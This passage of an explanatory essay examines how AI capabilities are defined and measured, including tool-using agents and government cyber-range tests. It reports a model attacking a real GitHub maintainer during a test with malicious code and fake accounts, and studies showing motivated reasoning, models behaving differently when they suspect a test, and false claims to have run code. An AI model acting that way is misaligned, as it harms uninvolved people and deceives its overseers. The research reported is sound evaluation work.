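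Wrong answers are just as ambiguous, because code can run properly and still produce one. In another of Gurram's experiments, the scaffold secretly changed one detail of an agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. The tool could then run without error and return the weather for the wrong city. These changes raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The logs recorded both the call the model wrote and the different call the scaffold executed. So even a genuine tool call in a transcript doesn't prove that this exact call ran.

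Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either, because its reply is more text from the same source. o3's story about the lost prime answered this kind of question. OpenAI's training might make such replies more reliable on average, but a reader would still need other evidence to check a particular reply.

The most useful evidence of whether code ran comes from outside the model. In Degrave's terminal and Transluce's tests, the model was connected to nothing that could run code, which is enough to show that no code ran. When a model does have tools, the scaffold can log each call it executes, with the exact inputs, the time and the result. If the program was supposed to create a file, someone can look for the file on the disk. If it was supposed to contact another computer, that computer may have its own record of the request.

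Logs can contain errors too, so it helps to rerun the call. Gurram did this for 10,396 logged results from simulated tools, and all of them matched. This check works only for tools that always give the same output for the same input, which a live weather service doesn't. Gurram also mentions earlier work on signed receipts, in which a tool's result comes with a cryptographic signature. Without the secret key, a model can't produce a valid signature for a call that never ran, even if it can write a convincing imitation of a log.

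## What it means to say that a model can do something

A log can show whether code ran on one occasion. Saying that a model *can* run code, add, or write a convincing phishing email makes a claim about other occasions too, most of which will never happen. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that people routinely make such claims without examining what they mean. Their own answer is roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried, and most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as trying.

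### What counts as the model

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that its weights and architecture determine. This function takes a list of tokens and gives a score to each possible next token. They leave out the hardware, because people rarely claim that GPT-4 can do something on one chip but not on another. Everything else is a *background condition*. This includes the software that splits text into tokens, the temperature, the prompt, hidden instructions that a company inserts before the user's first message, filters that block some outputs, and outside systems that act on the model's text. An evaluator can change any of these and still be testing the same model. Further training changes the weights, so it produces a new model.

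They treat "weights and architecture" and "the function" as the same thing, but two networks can compute the same function by different steps, just as two programs can find the same sum in different ways. This matters because they later accept that evaluators may have to look at a model's internal steps to tell what it is doing, and a function in the mathematical sense has no internal steps. It is safer to identify the model with its architecture and weights, as the UK Supreme Court did with neural networks.

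An evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. To test whether a model can add two-digit numbers, the evaluator could ask it to add pairs of them and accept only correct sums. A benchmark applies such a decision to a fixed set of questions and gives a score. But no benchmark can define a capability, because people will use the model in situations its questions don't cover. Most capabilities, such as organising one particular person's calendar, also have no benchmark.

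### Reliability, competence and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He might guess correctly on a single vase, so we would want to see him succeed with many. A program that outputs random tokens will occasionally reply "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", but we wouldn't say that it can add. Harding and Sharadin therefore require *reliability*, though for a harmful capability even one success may be a concern.

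They also use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, what someone is able to do, and *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. Kevin doesn't lose his skill when he misjudges a vase in bad light. A language model's performance can change a great deal with the prompt, the way the software picks tokens, or even the way it splits up the text, while the weights stay the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that hasn't been trained to answer questions. It may fail a psychological test because it can't reply in the required format, yet give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

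*Elicitation* is the choice of prompts, tools and settings meant to bring out a capability. A model may fail a test only because the elicitation was poor. Differences in elicitation also make it difficult to compare models with people, because human participants often get instructions and practice questions that models don't.

Finally, success must not be a *coincidence*. Kevin might have memorised the vases in the test. Or he might be picking out the worn vases, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Researchers have found language models doing both. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early model from Google that scored well on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on rules of thumb, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, and did worse on examples where these rules fail. Other researchers testing GPT-4's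 causal reasoning found that it had memorised most of one of their datasets.

### Two definitions

According to Harding and Sharadin, most practitioners assume roughly that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. This definition doesn't count failures with a bad prompt against the model. But it doesn't exclude coincidence either, so a model that had memorised every answer in the test would meet it.

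By their own definition, a model can do a task if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model is trying when its output is best explained as directed at the task. To check for this, they suggest changing the input. A change that matters to the task should change the output, and a change that doesn't matter should leave it the same.

For addition, replacing 23 with 24 matters and rewording the question doesn't. The table shows what we would expect from a model that follows its instructions:

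| Prompt | Original output | 23 becomes 24 | "The sum of 23 and 34" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 58 | 57 | yes |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | 57 | no |
| Reply to every question with a random number from 50 to 60. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | varies | varies | no |

The original output is correct in all three rows, but only the first is evidence of adding. In the second row, the model probably just repeated the requested number. We can check this by changing the instruction to "output 62" and seeing whether the answer changes too. If the evaluator changes the sum, the new one needs a different total, so 24 + 33 would be useless because it is also 57.

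### The procedure and its limits

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure:

1. Choose a capability, write many questions that test it, and decide what counts as success.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Put every question to the model under each set of conditions.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to discard every output that isn't directed at the task.
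5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it has the capability. Otherwise, conclude that it doesn't.

Comparing two models therefore means giving each one the prompt that suits it best. Giving both the same prompt, though it seems fairer, may handicap one of them, just as bad light might bother Kevin more than a colleague.

The authors admit that the test with two changes has several limits. It measures only behaviour, so it can't separate capabilities that always lead to the same outputs, such as understanding a sentence and being sensitive to which words tend to go together. It also needs changes that leave the correct answer the same, and some tasks allow hardly any. In translation, for example, almost any rewording of the text calls for a different translation. It may also be unclear how much rewording is enough to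 rule out memorised answers. Since several explanations can fit the same outputs, evaluators may have to study the model's internal calculations, as researchers have done for addition.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a test of whether models' votes on proposed taxes respond sensibly to facts such as a household's income. Passing shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are right. A model could pass by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income, without weighing the details of the case.

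The test with two changes can also go wrong in a way that Harding and Sharadin don't discuss. Suppose the prompt is "Give an answer one higher than the correct one. What is 23 + 34?" A model that follows the instruction outputs 58. It outputs 59 if we change 23 to 24, and still outputs 58 if we reword the sum. The test therefore counts it as trying to add and failing, even though being wrong by exactly one every time is good evidence that it can add. The full definition avoids this mistake, because the best explanation of the model's answers is that it is following the instruction. The mistake would matter most for a model that underperformed on purpose whatever the prompt, since no other conditions would reveal what it could do.

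### Whether a function can try

When Harding and Sharadin say that a model is "trying to add", they mean only that treating its output as an attempt at a sum best predicts how that output would change with the input. Trying usually involves effort and intention, which a mathematical function lacks, but they say their use of the word doesn't depend on either. A pocket calculator also tries to add in this sense, which is harmless as long as nobody reads more into the word.

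The definition is harder to apply to a model that never tries. Read as plain logic, "whenever it tries, it succeeds" is true of anything that makes no attempts, because there are no failed attempts to make it false. A program that always outputs "57" would then count as able to translate Chinese. The authors don't intend this reading, and they warn against trusting a result that rests on a narrow range of attempts.

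But they do take one version of the problem seriously. Developers train chatbots not to produce hate speech. This usually makes the model less likely to try, but the right prompt can still elicit it. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt ever did. It might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, but most of us would say that it no longer can.

They borrow a possible fix from work on human abilities. It requires that some action be practically available to the model, and that the model would normally succeed at the task if it tried that action. They measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as the action. This excludes the program that only outputs "57", but it doesn't settle how small a probability is too small. Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so almost every action is available to a language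 model to some tiny degree.

### Failures that don't count

Step 4 of the procedure can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose we ask a model for 100 sums. It gets 60 right, and still gets them right when we reword the questions. It gets 10 wrong and gives the same wrong answers after rewording. It gets the other 30 wrong and gives a different wrong answer each time we reword the question. Its raw score is 60%. The procedure discards the last 30 because the answers change with the wording, so the score becomes 60 out of 70, or 86%.

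The test counts only consistent mistakes, so it misses the erratic ones that a reliability requirement is meant to catch. The model may have been doing something other than adding in those 30 cases, but careless adding would also produce erratic mistakes.

In other cases it seems right to discard failures. When the Code World Model kept answering "0 ms" to questions about running time, it wasn't estimating, so those answers are weak evidence of how well it estimates. But if we discarded them all, a good score on the rest wouldn't justify saying that the model can predict running times.

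Harding and Sharadin don't set a limit on how many outputs an evaluator may discard. The simplest remedy is to report both how often the model tries the task and how often its attempts succeed, which in the example are 70% and 86%. This would also show how different prompts help. On their account, including a few solved examples mainly gets a model to try the right task, while asking it to write out its working makes success more likely once it tries.

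### How much help a prompt may give

We wouldn't say a model can add if the prompt contained the answer. Harding and Sharadin think their "if" clause excludes this case, because a model that repeats an answer isn't trying to add. But they count any procedure that turns a question into an input as a prompting strategy. A strategy could therefore compute each sum itself and send the model "Say 57" for 23 + 34 and "Say 58" for 24 + 34. The output would change with the numbers and stay the same when the question was reworded, so the model would pass. To detect this, the evaluator has to make the strategy supply a wrong number and see whether the model repeats it.

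Most prompts give help that is harder to classify. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, a 2025 philosophy paper, distinguishes blocked abilities from missing ones. Someone with a brain injury may know English but be unable to use it, and removing the obstacle would be enough to restore the ability, whereas a missing ability requires adding something. A prompt that explains the answer format removes an obstacle, but one that contains every rule of a procedure, like the prompt that let Llama 4 imitate a Turing machine, adds most of what the task requires. Success with such a prompt is better evidence that the model can look up and apply rules than that it already had the ability being tested.

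But asking a model to write out its working doesn't fit either description well. The request contains no information about the answer, so it seems only to remove an obstacle. Yet it also gives the model many more forward passes, which some problems require.

Evaluators can measure how much difference help makes to a model's performance. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) tests models that handle images as well as text on each task three times: without help, with correct answers to the earlier steps the task depends on, and with false answers to those steps. A model that succeeds only when given the correct answers can do the last step but not the whole task.

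In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) similarly ask whether further training brings out a capability that the model already had or teaches a new one. The two cases can look the same at first, because the model fails whether the capability is hidden or missing. They measure the surprise, in bits, of each correct answer just before the model trains on it. From each value they subtract the average surprise of new examples after training, and then they add up the differences.

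Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions in a row. Its surprise is 1 bit on a question where it gives each answer a probability of one half, and 0 where it gives the right answer a probability of 1. The total is the sum, over the questions, of how far the model's surprise is above its final level. A model that learns the task from a single example has a surprise of 1 bit on the first question and 0 after that, so its total is 1 bit. Another model improves steadily from 1 bit on the first question to 0.1 on the tenth, and stays at 0.1 on new questions. Its total is 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1 + 0 = 4.5 bits. If the answers were random, neither model could improve, and the total would be about zero.

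A low total suggests that the model already had the capability, which matters for safety because someone with few resources could bring it out. But a low total isn't proof, because a very simple new rule also takes only a few bits to teach. The measure quantifies how much help the model received, but it doesn't provide a threshold for how much is too much.

### When scaffolding makes a new model

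Harding and Sharadin admit that their boundary around the model is largely a convention. They suggest treating a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. When the software around a model becomes very complex, for example by chaining many calls together, they think it is appropriate to speak of a new model.

The trouble with this rule is that the boundary between the model and its background conditions depends on what evaluators happen to vary. Someone who downloads the weights can change the hidden instructions, but someone who uses the same model through a company's website can't, so the instructions would be a background condition for the first person and part of the model for the second. The paper itself says that it counts the splitting of text into tokens as a background condition partly because a few researchers have varied it.

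It is clearer to reserve the word "model" for the language model itself and give the larger system its own name. *Agentic Large Language Models* does this by defining an agent as a language model plus a "harness", its word for the scaffold. It describes an experiment with Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The improved play was a capability of the whole system.

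Scaffolding can also take a capability away. If a filter blocked every harmful output, then on Harding and Sharadin's account the model would still have the harmful capability, but the model and filter together would not. A regulator might care more about the system if the company controls all access to it, and more about the model if anyone could steal or download the weights.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) builds these distinctions into a list of what an evaluation should report. The list includes the model's exact version, how the evaluators accessed it, the settings, any tools, and the limit on tokens or queries. With this information, readers can work out whether a result is about the model they have in mind.

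### Capability as a measured trait

All the definitions so far give a yes or no. Psychologists who design tests usually estimate an ability on a scale instead, and Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, do the same for language models. They use 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. A common formula for the chance of success is

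*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* determines how steeply the chance falls as questions get harder.

Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test had contained far more questions at level 5, the score would have fallen below 40%, but the estimated ability would still have been 4.3, because it is meant to describe the model regardless of which questions are on the test.

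By using several scales together, we can predict that a model will fail a question and explain why. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would expect the model to fail because its ability falls short on the second scale, even though it exceeds the demands on the other three. Zhou and colleagues predicted which questions a model would get right, and their predictions were especially good, compared with other methods, on unfamiliar tests.

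This approach is more informative than a yes or no, but an ability of 4.3 doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with everything below that level. If *a* is 1, its chance of success at level 3 is about 79%, and if *a* is 2, it is about 93%. The method also relies on the answers the model gave, so if the model refused many questions or got a poor prompt, its estimated ability would be too low.

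### Performance that survives rewording

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability as average performance that is well above a baseline and survives minor changes to the question and prompt. For Harding and Sharadin, a model only has to succeed under one good set of conditions. Because Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues average over prompts, their definition puts less weight on a model's best performance and more on what an ordinary user would get.

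To allow for hidden abilities, the paper also separates *latent* capabilities, which prompting or *steering* can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Steering means adding a vector to the model's internal vectors while it runs. In one experiment, the researchers took a vector associated with step-by-step reasoning from a model with 14 billion weights and added a converted version to a related model half the size. The smaller model's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without training. They conclude that the ability was latent. But steering adds something to the calculation, so it isn't obvious that the unsteered model could already do what the steered one did.

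*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) treats stability as separate from capability. It defines "intelligence" as the capacity to reach correct conclusions from evidence, and "integrity" as reaching conclusions determined only by the evidence. A model with integrity gives the same answer when the same problem is presented differently. On this view, a model whose answers change with the wording may be very capable but unreliable.

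### Whether outputs are ever enough

Some researchers think that even consistent success can't establish competence by itself. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise claims about Centaur, a version of Llama trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of the human mind. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a model shares people's mechanisms because it matches their behaviour. They found that, on one of the tasks, other language models given only information about the task predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

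The criticism is sound as far as mechanisms go, but outputs can still be evidence of capability. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, though by different mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise can add, though it doesn't carry as schoolchildren do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two senses of capability. A capability can mean that a model's outputs match the desired ones over a stated range of inputs, or that the model contains a particular internal computation. Outputs can directly support a claim of the first kind, but they support the second only indirectly, by ruling out alternatives.

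The definitions can disagree about the same results. Suppose a model gets 95% of two-digit sums right when they contain a plus sign and 30% when they are written in words:

| Approach | Can the model add two-digit numbers? |
|---|---|
| Usual definition | Yes, because it succeeds reliably when the prompt uses a plus sign |
| Harding and Sharadin | Perhaps, but the evaluator would have to discard many answers that changed with the wording |
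| Zhou and colleagues | To a degree that depends on how many questions of each kind are in the test |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | No, because performance doesn't survive rewording |
| *Intelligence Without Integrity* | It has the skill but isn't stable |
| Da Pelo and colleagues | The scores don't show whether it adds as people do |

Everyone listed in this table can accept both percentages. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model for sums written in words can ignore the definitions and look at the 30%. The definitions matter more when we don't know in advance how people will use the model, or when we suspect that a better prompt would reveal something dangerous.

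### What a model tends to do

A *propensity* is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A model might be able to assign staff to tasks well but tend to give the best tasks to men. Improving its planning wouldn't correct that tendency.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that propensities also work differently from capabilities. More ability never makes a right answer less likely, but a propensity that is too strong or too weak can. One question in the paper offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The paper therefore gives each question an ideal range for the propensity. A model's chance of success rises as its propensity passes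 the lower limit and falls as it passes the upper one. Removing the upper limit gives the ordinary formula for ability.

The researchers tested twelve models with instructions that pushed them towards one extreme or the other, and most changed their behaviour accordingly. When the researchers then predicted which questions the models would get right, taking propensities into account as well as capabilities helped only slightly. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was clear only when they predicted results on a benchmark they had left out. The improvement was 0.019 on a measure of how often a prediction ranks a success above a failure, where guessing scores 0.5. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the work to more traits.

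The discarded outputs in Harding and Sharadin's procedure also measure propensity. They show how often a model tries, whereas how often it succeeds when it tries is closer to a capability. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting the propensity when the question is what a model will do in practice. To find a capability, an evaluator looks for the conditions that suit the model best, but measuring a propensity requires the conditions that the model will meet in use.

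In Transluce's tests, o3 had no way to run code but tended to say that it had run some. OpenAI connected o3 to Python in ChatGPT, which gave the system the ability to run code. How often it then ran code, and how often it only claimed to, would still depend on its tendencies.

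## Language models that act through tools

Other software reads a language model's text and carries out the actions the model seems to take, such as editing files or sending messages. An agent, which combines the model with a scaffold and tools, can therefore do things the model alone cannot.

### From text to action

Suppose a user asks an agent how many lines there are in a file called expenses.csv. The file is on the user's computer and nobody has pasted it into the conversation, so the model has no way to know. The agent answers like this:

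1. The scaffold puts the question into the model's input, along with a description of the available tools. One of them runs commands on the computer, and the description gives its name and the format for using it.
2. The generation loop produces tokens as usual. This time they form a tool call: `{"tool": "shell", "command": "wc -l expenses.csv"}`.
3. The scaffold recognises the format, stops the generation loop and extracts the command. It may also compare the command with a list of forbidden ones or ask the user for permission.
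4. The computer runs `wc`, a small standard program that counts the lines in the file and outputs "212 expenses.csv".
5. The scaffold converts this output into tokens and adds them to the model's input. The loop starts again, and the model writes that the file has 212 lines.

If the tokens in step 2 had spelled out the command to delete the file, the model would have done the same kind of arithmetic, but the file would be gone after step 4.

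A chatbot without tools can produce the same tool call, but the user just sees a line of text in curly brackets and nothing else happens. A badly written scaffold, on the other hand, might run anything that looks like a tool call, including a command that the model had only quoted as an example of what not to do.

So a model can cause a program to run somewhere else if other software acts on the model's output. "Cause" has its ordinary meaning here. If the model had written a different file name, the computer would have read a different file.

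On a long task, the agent makes hundreds of passes through steps 2 to 5, and the text can become too long for the model to take as input. Many scaffolds then have the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, which engineers call *compaction*.

### Breaking into a fictional company

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, uses agents to measure how well models can attack computer networks, running the tests on practice networks called *cyber ranges*. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results on its hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers of an earlier range, The Last Ones, deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route, so the models had to find their own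 way in.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title are from the fastest run, which cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and nobody has reported how long human attackers would need.

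Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network, but they don't show that it always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time.

The conditions matter as much as the scores:

- The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, so the results don't tell us what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.
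- The range had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold.
- The models had no internet access. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search through.

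The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9. That is reasonable for what the models can do on this range, because better prompts or a larger budget could only reveal more. But the results don't set a minimum for what the models would achieve against a real company, where a security team might catch the same agent in its first hour, or the agent might never get inside without the accidental foothold. In its next version, the institute plans to separate getting into the network from acting inside it by starting some runs outside and others from a foothold.

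### A real maintainer in the middle of a test

In July 2026, during another of the institute's tests, a model attacked people who had no connection to the test. The task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is, and had disabled the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general-release models.

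The model, Claude Mythos 5, searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for projects related to the theme of the exercise. It found one whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer did not accept the change. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the episode as a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm.

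Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that on 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute reviewed 122 runs of the challenge and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

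Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. It did not accept the test setting as an excuse, and called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute accepted part of the blame because its set-up choices had "to some degree" made the behaviour possible.

### Replaying the attack

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They took the record of the original run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and had it compacted into a summary. The summary described real people as simulated, so they corrected this. They also added up to 16 further statements that the maintainer was a real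 person unrelated to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

Correcting the mistake did not stop the attack, which suggests that the mistake had not caused it. After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 statements in place. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

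"Continued the attack" includes preparing for an attack as well as attempting or completing one. The size of the gap between what models said and did depended on the question. The researchers found a gap in six of the seven models in their main comparison when they asked whether attacking would cause harm, but the gap was clear in just three (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

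Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In about 90% of its answers to that question, it cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes called the dates suspicious because they were in 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions allow a model to finish its task. They admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

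They also built 100 new scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. Each scenario gave the model a security challenge with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
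|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

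Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognising the tests explains the improvement. The scenarios can't settle this disagreement, and a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test could behave differently when it doesn't recognise one.

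### A test, a simulation and the world

No command ran in any of the replays or the 100 scenarios. Whenever a model wrote a tool call, software passed it to another language model, which made up a plausible result. This is the same setup as Degrave's pretended terminal, except that a model types the commands instead of a person.

In the replays, then, the maintainer really was simulated. When Mythos 5 answered that attacking would harm a real person, it was right about the situation in its summary and wrong about what would actually happen. This doesn't make the finding meaningless, because the question was what the model would do with certain information, and that information said the target was real. It does mean that the words "real" and "simulated" need some care, because they can describe several different set-ups:

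| Setting | What happens to a tool call | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | nothing | only the reader |
| The replays and the 100 scenarios | another model invents the result | only the text of the run |
| Zero Energy | a computer runs the command on the practice network | the institute's own machines |
| The test in July | a computer runs the command, with the internet available | other people's projects and accounts |

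Zero Energy is a simulated company with fictional secrets, but the models ran real programs on a network and actually broke into it. In the replays, the computing was fictional too.

The word "test" describes why people set something up, not what the tool calls can reach. The events of July were a test from the institute's point of view, but the maintainer received a real malicious submission and real messages from fake accounts.

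A model can't reliably tell whether its tool results are real, because everything it learns about the outside world arrives as tokens. In one of the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 inspected the security certificate of what appeared to be GitHub, found that it was genuine, and concluded that it was on the real site. But another model had invented both the certificate and the result of the check. In another run, Opus 5 noted that the "ok" from such a check might itself be made up. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

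Models also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none as severe. Unlike Mythos 5 in July, these models had at least been misinformed by the people running the test.

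Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because such statements often rest on bad reasons. But the statement still weakens the evidence. An agent that correctly recognises that a maintainer is fictional and attacks anyway has broken the rules of its task, but we can't be sure it would do the same to a real person.

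### One model with and without tools

For tasks that call for an answer rather than a change to a computer, we can measure how much tools add by giving the same model the same questions with and without them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it published both scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The model scored 40.0% without tools and 53.1% with tools, which included web search and code execution.

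So out of every 100 questions, the model got 60 wrong on its own, and tools turned at least 13 of those wrong answers (about 22%) into right ones. The true number could be higher, because a misleading web page might also have led the model to give some wrong answers where it would otherwise have been right.

The weights were the same both times, but an agent that searches the web reads and writes far more text before it answers, so the model runs more forward passes. A search can also turn up a fact that the model never learned, or even a page that discusses the exam question. The gain of 13 points therefore combines the effects of better access to information, exact calculation and the extra forward passes.

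The gain also depends heavily on the task. An interpreter would make it almost trivial to predict what a short program prints, but would help far less with the Codoku puzzles. Comparing scores with and without tools makes little sense on Zero Energy. Any model without tools would score zero, because success requires getting into another computer, which a model can't do by writing text that nobody acts on.

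### Whose capability it is

When the agent reports that the file has 212 lines, the program `wc` did the counting. If `wc` had a bug and returned 211, the agent would have got the answer wrong however good its model was. One view is therefore that the model gets no credit for what a tool does. Percepta's comparison with people and aeroplanes expresses the same idea.

This seems right about the counting, but counting is only part of the task. Something also had to work out that the question was about a file, choose a suitable program, write the command correctly and interpret the output, and `wc` does none of this. Choosing and using tools is a separate ability, and models differ in it. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same range as the two Astra models and never broke in. The institute notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed this, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-5.6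 Sol was incapable. But if the tools alone were responsible for success, it would be hard to explain why changing the model changed the outcome so completely.

The Astra models also built and repaired some of their own tools during the runs, which the institute hadn't seen on its ranges before. We usually give a programmer who writes a program to find primes some credit for finding them, and it would be odd to give a model none for the results of programs it wrote.

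GPT-6.2 Astra would not have broken into the network without tools, and the tools would not have done so with nothing to direct them. Because both were necessary, we can't say what percentage of the success came from the model, just as we can't say what percentage of a rectangle's area comes from its width. We can still test what difference it makes to replace one part while keeping the others the same, as the comparison of the three OpenAI models does.

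In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, who later helped develop the role-play account of chatbots, distinguishes the "bare-bones" language model, which only predicts how a text continues, from the system in which engineers embed it. He thinks it is more reasonable to say that a system has beliefs if it regularly checks a reference source such as Wikipedia and corrects itself accordingly, because it can then adjust those beliefs in response to evidence. But the model inside such a system has no more access to the world than it had before.

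The expenses file illustrates Shanahan's distinction. If someone adds a line to expenses.csv and asks again, the agent will answer 213. That sensitivity to the file belongs to the whole system, since without the scaffold the same model might still answer 212 or make up a number. But a scaffold isn't enough to connect a system to the world. In the replays, Mythos 5 had a scaffold and received a tool result after every call, yet nothing outside the text could have changed those results. Shanahan's distinction therefore needs the further condition that the results come from the things they appear to describe.

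Shanahan's argument is mainly about beliefs, and it supports a weaker conclusion about capabilities. "The model can break into a hardened network" is misleading if it refers to the weights alone, but it is natural shorthand for what the weights make possible when connected to ordinary tools. This shorthand is reasonable as long as those tools are cheap and widely available. It would be less reasonable if the scaffold contained a detailed plan of attack written by human experts.

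We could also attribute the capability to the user. In Fred Dretske's view, people add by using adding machines. By the same reasoning, someone who directs an agent to break into a network breaks into it by using the agent. The user's capability is often what matters in practice. With GPT-6.2 Astra stripped of its safeguards, a person who knows nothing about computer security could perhaps do something for a few hundred dollars that they couldn't do before. Someone with only the public version may not gain that ability, even though both versions are based on the same model.

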